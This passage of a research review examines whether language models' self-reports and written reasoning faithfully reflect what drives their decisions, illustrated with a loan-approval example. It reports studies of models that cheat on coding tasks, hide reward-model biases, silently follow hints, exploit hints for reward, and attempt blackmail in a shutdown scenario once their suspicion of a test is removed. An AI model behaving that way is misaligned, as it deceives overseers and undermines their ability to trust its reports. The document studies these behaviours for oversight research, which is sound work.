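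Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) have come closest to running this test in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They trained Qwen3 32B on the choices of 100 characters, using a small set of added parameters called an adapter, and never trained it to report. At an early checkpoint, the model chose well but described its preferences poorly, with a correlation of only 0.25 between its stated and learned preference weights. At a later checkpoint, the correlation had risen to 0.83.

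The researchers froze both checkpoints and trained a further adapter on each, using the same choices by a character that neither had seen. They kept 32 pairs of models in which both learned to choose well but only the one built on the later checkpoint reported the new preferences accurately. A change to the preferences can therefore reach one model's reports and not the other's. Because the researchers selected pairs with a clear contrast, the results do not show how often this happens.

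They then estimated how much each part of the new adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean that both tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions. Contributions to reporting peaked at layer 38 in both groups. Contributions to choosing also peaked there in the accurate reporters, but in the others they peaked at layer 49, too late for earlier layers to use the preference in a report.

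This fits the explanation that a model can fail to report a variable because the variable forms in the wrong layer. A further experiment on Qwen3 14B, which has 40 layers, supports this explanation. The model did not learn to report accurately when the researchers trained all its layers on choices, but it did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20, which forced it to store the preferences early. So researchers may be able to make a variable more reportable by changing where a model learns it, without training the model on reports.

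The experiment still differs from the full test because Atkinson and colleagues changed the preferences by training on new choices, which could have taught the reports directly, and because the models had no earlier training in reporting. Other studies first train the model to report, then change what it has to report. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes training one adapter on many fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known change in behaviour. The researchers then attach the adapter to a version not used in that training and ask what changed. The question is the same each time, so an accurate answer has to depend on the version. But a version might infer the answer by predicting how it would respond, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026), an earlier paper on the method, leaves to future work the question of whether such reports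 are introspective in the strict sense.

*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) offers tighter control. It trains a small model to name which of ten sentences a vector was injected at, with the sentence chosen at random each time. The visible text gives no clue to the position, so the model can't work out the answer from a theory of how models behave. However, the position of an injection isn't a variable the model ordinarily uses. None of these studies trains a model to report a variable it does ordinarily use and then edits that variable in the activations.

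### When training a report changes behaviour

Training a model to talk about a situation can also change how it acts there, even when nobody asks it to comment. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this with a method called counterfactual reflection training. If a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for speech, teaching it what to say should also affect its behavior.

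The researchers collected ten thousand unfinished tasks from Claude Haiku 4.5 and interrupted each with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" Haiku's prompt included twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, to help it write an answer. The researchers then removed the principles from the prompt and trained the model to produce the same answer without them. They trained it only on the answer, not on how to continue the task.

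In the tests, nobody interrupted the model or asked it to reflect. In one test, Haiku had to continue 27 transcripts with a progress summary. In each transcript, an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one to report. Another test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as exaggerating a legal risk to earn higher fees. A language model graded the answers from 0 for open disclosure to 1 for full deception.

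After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens before the model wrote anything. The researchers then removed the lens vectors for such words, 176 in the first test and 63 in the second, from both the original and the trained model.

| Mean score | Original | Trained | Original, vectors removed | Trained, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
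| Deceptive role-plays | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

Removing the vectors eliminated most of the benefit for invented bugs. The original model's score did not change, so the edit probably did not just make models less honest in general. The role-plays give weaker evidence, because removing the vectors also made the original model more deceptive. With the vectors removed from both models, the gap between them was still 0.25, about three quarters of its earlier size. So most of the improvement in the role-plays must have come through other representations or through changes that the lens did not detect.

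The result for invented bugs is strong evidence that a model can use the same form of representation in its reports and its silent reasoning. The researchers trained only what the model would say, but its behaviour also changed, largely through directions that the lens associates with saying those words. Training a model to report a variable may therefore alter the process that the report is meant to describe, so investigators should measure the behaviour again after training.

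The effect probably depends on whether the behaviour uses the shared form. A model can apply the concept of honesty to many decisions. If the count that controls line breaks is in a private format, training a model to state the count should leave its line breaks unchanged. If the line breaks did change, the wrapping circuit would be more closely connected to the model's reports than the swap experiments suggest.

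## Deciding how far to rely on an explanation

Most people who receive a model's explanation can't edit its activations, so they have to decide how far to trust the explanation on weaker evidence. How much evidence they need depends on what they plan to do with it. A programmer who asks why a program crashed can try the suggested fix. A bank that turns down a loan application may have to tell the applicant why, and a plausible but false reason could lead her to change the wrong thing.

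In an invented example, an applicant earns $4,000 a month, pays $1,800 a month towards her debts, started her job eight months ago and missed two credit-card payments last year. She has attached a short, informal letter. The bank's model recommends rejection. When the bank asks why, the model's explanation is that her debt payments take up 45 percent of her income, that she is new to her job and that she has missed payments, with the debt as the deciding factor.

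### Claims about content and claims about operation

The reply contains several claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The claims that the model considered the debt, the job and the missed payments are about content. The claim that the debt was the deciding factor is about operation, meaning how the model combined or weighed what it considered. The applicant will probably also assume that nothing else made a difference. This is another claim about content, and it is the hardest to check because the list of things that might have mattered is endless.

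To support a claim about content, the bank needs evidence that the recommendation depends on the item. It can get this evidence by changing the item in the application and running the model again. Testing whether the reply is grounded requires a change inside the model.

The bank needs to test a claim about how the model operates on more than one applicant, because different rules can give the same answer for one applicant. The model might add up penalty points for each problem, reject everyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income, or reject only people who have both high debts and missed payments. All three rules reject this applicant. The bank can tell them apart only by testing applications for which they give different answers, such as one with high debts and a perfect payment record.

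Models' claims about their own operation have also been less accurate. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but described a method it had not used, and even models trained to report their preference weights did so imperfectly.

### Whether written reasoning mentions a hint

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers test how complete this reasoning is by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether a model that follows the hint also mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that cues such as an expert's suggested answer changed what models chose, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint on multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned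 it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then with each hint in turn. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option, and a hint counted as influential only if the model switched to that option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the model acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 such cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent, and the number of parameters a model used per token predicted little of this variation.

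Young also scored the same cases a second way, counting any telltale phrase as an acknowledgment and sending only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags around the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
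| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint shows why the two methods differ. Models nearly always named the professor, but Claude Sonnet 4 judged that their reasoning relied on the hint in only about half the cases. A model can mention a hint without saying that it changed the answer.

The rates also depend on the experiment. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8 percent of the time in Young's study, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may all have contributed.

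Someone who reads only a model's final answer will miss most disclosures of the hint. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' reasoning but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, though a short answer to a multiple-choice question would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

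### Hints that arrive through tools or need calculation

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, set a stricter standard by asking whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to a preference. The questions covered topics such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. The preference appeared in either the user's message or the result of a tool call. It was either summarized or left for the model to infer from raw material such as Slack messages.

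All 15 open-weight models stated the decision less often when the preference came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer it. To measure what a reader of the reasoning would miss, Gema and colleagues calculated:

silent adoption = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those that state the decision)

If a model follows the preference in half its answers and discloses this in 60 percent of those, it adopts the preference silently in 20 percent of all answers. Delivering the preference through a tool instead of in the user's message raised silent adoption by 3 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because silent adoption rose for preferences in the user's message. So if a bank's model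 fetches customer files through a tool, a test with hints in the prompt may not predict what the model will disclose.

Models leave less out of their stated reasoning when following a hint requires calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on a task that Scott Emmons and colleagues had tried only on Google's Gemini. Simple hints gave a wrong answer, while complex hints required a calculation such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. Here the sum is 23 + 3 = 26, and dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which corresponds to option C.

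With simple hints, models silently chose the hinted option 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they did with no hint. With complex hints, this difference nearly disappeared for most models, probably because they could not do the calculation without writing it down. Models often wrote out the working even when they did not need to. But nobody had told them to hide anything, and Dhoot and colleagues warn that training a model against a monitor could remove the habit of writing out the working.

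The written reasoning of newer models does not always reveal more. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, suggested that the model's written reasoning was less faithful in some scenarios than an earlier model's.

### Silence about a hint does not show inability

A hint is part of the prompt's text, so a model that can quote the question can also quote the hint, and leaving it out of an explanation is non-disclosure. In line wrapping, the count that controls the line break appears nowhere in the text and may be in a form that the model can't use in its reports. A hint study therefore can't show that a model is unable to report its procedural variables.

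The pattern of omissions also suggests non-disclosure. All five hints in the table were equally available as text, yet the same judge found acknowledgment rates ranging from 35.5 to 79.4 percent. Young also cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent. Training also affects disclosure. Dhoot and colleagues compared OLMo-3 across successive training stages and found that training on preferred answers reduced how often it followed hints, from 19 to 15 percent, but raised the share of those cases it concealed from 43 to 57 percent. The earlier version often wrote that it was giving in to the answer key, while the later one tended to look for an argument that led to the same option.

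The hint's influence is harder to classify than the hint itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a shortcut in which the prompt affects the answer directly rather than through the written steps. A model might be able to name the professor but have no access to the fact that the professor's opinion changed its answer. Asking "Did the prompt mention a professor?" tests only whether the model can name the hint. Testing whether it can report the influence would again require changing something inside the model.

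### Factors that nobody planted

A bank checking a model's decisions has no planted hint to look for, so it first has to find the factors the model might be using without mentioning them. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic way to do this. One language model reads a few applications and proposes factors that might matter. For each factor, the method produces pairs of applications that differ, as far as possible, only in that factor. It flags the factor if changing it reliably shifts the decision and the tested model cites it in its reasoning in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the decision changed.

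In 2,500 synthetic loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated a debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version but said good credit outweighed it in the other. The ratio was a real feature of the application, but it can't explain why the decisions differed, because it was the same in both versions. Two Gemma 3 models also favoured applications written in a formal style, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, without citing the style.

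Arcuschin and colleagues tested the method by instructing a model to favour particular factors. The method caught 85 percent of the biases they told the model to hide, and never flagged one that the model stated openly. "Bias" here means any consistent effect on decisions, whether or not it is unfair. The method can find only factors that a language model proposes, and the rewritten applications may differ in unintended ways.

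### Testing the loan explanation

The bank can test its own model's explanation in the following order:

1. Write out the explanation as separate claims, including the claim that nothing important is missing.
2. Change each stated factor in many applications and see whether the recommendation changes.
3. Do the same for plausible factors that the model did not mention.
4. Change several factors together to test any claim about how they combine.
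5. If the use of the explanation depends on its being grounded, edit the internal variable and compare the recommendation with the report.
6. Rely on the claims that pass, for cases like those in the test, and repeat the test when the model or the prompt changes.

Suppose the bank takes 400 applications similar to this one, of which the model approves 120, or 30 percent. It makes four changed versions of each. For every change, it counts the pairs that went from rejection to approval (a) and from approval to rejection (r). Some recommendations will change by chance, so it applies McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues also use:

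statistic = (a − r)² / (a + r)

If a factor has no effect, the statistic exceeds 3.84 only about 5 percent of the time. The invented results are:

| Change to the application | a | r | Approval rate | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt payments cut to 30% of income | 96 | 8 | +22 points | 74.5 |
| Missed payments removed | 56 | 12 | +11 points | 28.5 |
| Time in job raised to five years | 12 | 8 | +1 point | 0.8 |
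| Letter rewritten in a formal style | 31 | 11 | +5 points | 9.5 |

The recommendation clearly depends on the debt and the missed payments. Time in the job has little effect, probably no more than about 3 points, so the bank should not tell the applicant that staying longer would help. The model may have read the start date and given it almost no weight, but it should not have listed time in the job as a reason.

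The letter is a problem because the model's explanation left it out. Because the bank tested four factors, it needs a stricter threshold of about 6.2, which the result for the letter still exceeds. If the bank had tested 50 factors and picked this one out afterwards, the threshold would be about 10.8, and the bank would need more applications before concluding that style matters.

The claim "the debt was the deciding factor" needs a more exact meaning before anyone can test it. It could mean that this applicant would have got the loan if her debt had been lower and nothing else had changed. The bank runs three versions of her application 20 times each. The model approves it once as written, 16 times with the lower debt and 4 times without the missed payments. This supports the claim in that sense, but it doesn't show that debt always outweighs missed payments. Cutting her debt from 45 to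 42 percent might have helped less than a clean payment record, and there is no natural way to equate an amount of debt with a missed payment.

Across the 400 applications, making both changes raises the approval rate to 64 percent, close to the 63 percent expected from adding their separate effects. So the bank finds no sign of a rule that rejects people only when both problems are present.

None of this shows where the stated 45 percent came from. The application gives only the two dollar amounts, so the model must have worked out the ratio either while assessing the loan or when the bank asked for reasons. Suppose the model's developer finds the internal ratio and changes it from 45 to 30 percent while the model assesses the application and answers the bank's question. Over 100 runs, approvals rise from 5 to 60, but the model outputs "30 percent" in only 10 runs and "45 percent" in the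 other 90. By the measures used for swaps, the use effect is 55 points and the report effect is 10.

The model's recommendation therefore used the internal ratio, but its report mostly did not. The model seems to recalculate the figure from the application when someone asks. The bank can still give the applicant the figure of 45 percent, because it is correct, but it can't use the explanation to catch the model's mistakes. If the model had miscalculated the ratio as 60 percent and rejected her for that, it would probably still have reported 45 percent.

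### Looking for hidden aims with the J-lens

Changing one factor at a time works when people can list the factors. It works less well for a model with a hidden aim, because the aim may affect the output only occasionally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports in detail how the J-lens performed on the two models that researchers had trained to misbehave.

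The developers of one model trained it on documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then rewarded it on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat. Safety training afterwards only partly removed the problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave four checkpoints 40 ordinary coding requests and forced each reply to begin with "I". Terms such as "fake" and "secretly" were prominent in the lens at that word for all three corrupted checkpoints and essentially absent for a clean one. The lens showed nothing on requests that did not involve code.

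These terms appeared after training on documents alone, before the model received any reward for cheating. A prominent word in the lens is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the model is deceiving anyone in that reply.

The other model had learned to please biased reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when the user asked for 17 times 23, while the logit lens missed both words. Neither word appeared for a normal model on any prompt. However, Gurnee and colleagues already knew what each model was hiding, which helped them choose the words to count. An auditor who doesn't know would have to notice the odd words in a long list and work out what they meant.

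An audit of an ordinary model also altered the representations the lens had found. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens as it read the emails. When the researchers removed the directions for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test in its reasoning fell from 71 to 3 percent, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs, it still refused on ethical grounds.

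The model's suspicion that it was being tested seems to have contributed to its good behaviour. The experiment compared the edited model with the unedited one, so removing the same number of unrelated directions would help show how much of the change came from the general disruption of editing. Even so, an explanation that mentioned only ethics would have been incomplete in some runs.

Gurnee and colleagues warn against treating a clean readout as proof of safety. Well-practised computations can bypass the J-space, so a harmful behaviour might too if training had reinforced it often enough. A model could then sabotage code much as it wraps lines, with no revealing word appearing in the lens. The lens might also miss a plan that involves a concept with no single-token name. An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the readout therefore still needs to test the model's behaviour.

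### Whether untested reports count as evidence

Supporters of self-reports point out that a report can be useful without being complete. Suppose a hint sways 20 percent of a model's answers, and the model wrongly reports being swayed in 5 percent of the others. Both figures are invented. Suppose also that when a hint does sway the model, it reports this 70 percent of the time, which is close to Young's average. If the model reports that a hint swayed an answer, the probability that this is true rises from 20 to 78 percent. If it does not report this, the probability falls to 7 percent.

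Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a reason to trust some reports more, since Claude's answers about what it is thinking change to match edits to the J-space. Training could improve disclosure further.

The opposing view is that until someone intervenes on the model, a report shows only how the model talks. The calculation above depends on error rates that researchers can measure only when they know what influenced the answer. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's disclosure rate of 25 percent, silence about a possible influence would lower its probability only from 20 to about 16 percent. Disclosure rates can also fall when disclosure matters most. Young describes an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which models learned to exploit hints for reward but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

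A model's reasoning can also add little to what an observer already has. Gema and colleagues asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect when a model had tailored its answer to a preference. Given the conversation and the model's reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna scored an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73. The reasoning added at most 0.02 to this score, and had no clear benefit when the preference came through a tool. A weaker monitor, GPT-4o-mini, gained slightly more.

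Interventions also have limits. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that evidence from inside a model is too fragile unless researchers also test behaviour in many contexts. They cite a classifier that seemed to detect from a model's activations whether statements were true, but failed when the statements contained a negation. A representation that seems to track truth might instead track what experts commonly believe. In the loan case, an edit that works on one application form might fail on another.

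A single explanation from an untested model gives the bank ideas to check and little more, so the sceptics are right about that case. But their demand for an intervention is too strict for reports with known error rates, because people can use an instrument without knowing how it works if they have checked it against the truth. Those error rates hold only for the conditions in which someone measured them, so the bank has to measure them again if the developer retrains the model or the bank moves the customer's file from the prompt to a tool. Evidence that the report draws on the variable behind the decision would give the bank some reason to expect the new rates to resemble the old ones.
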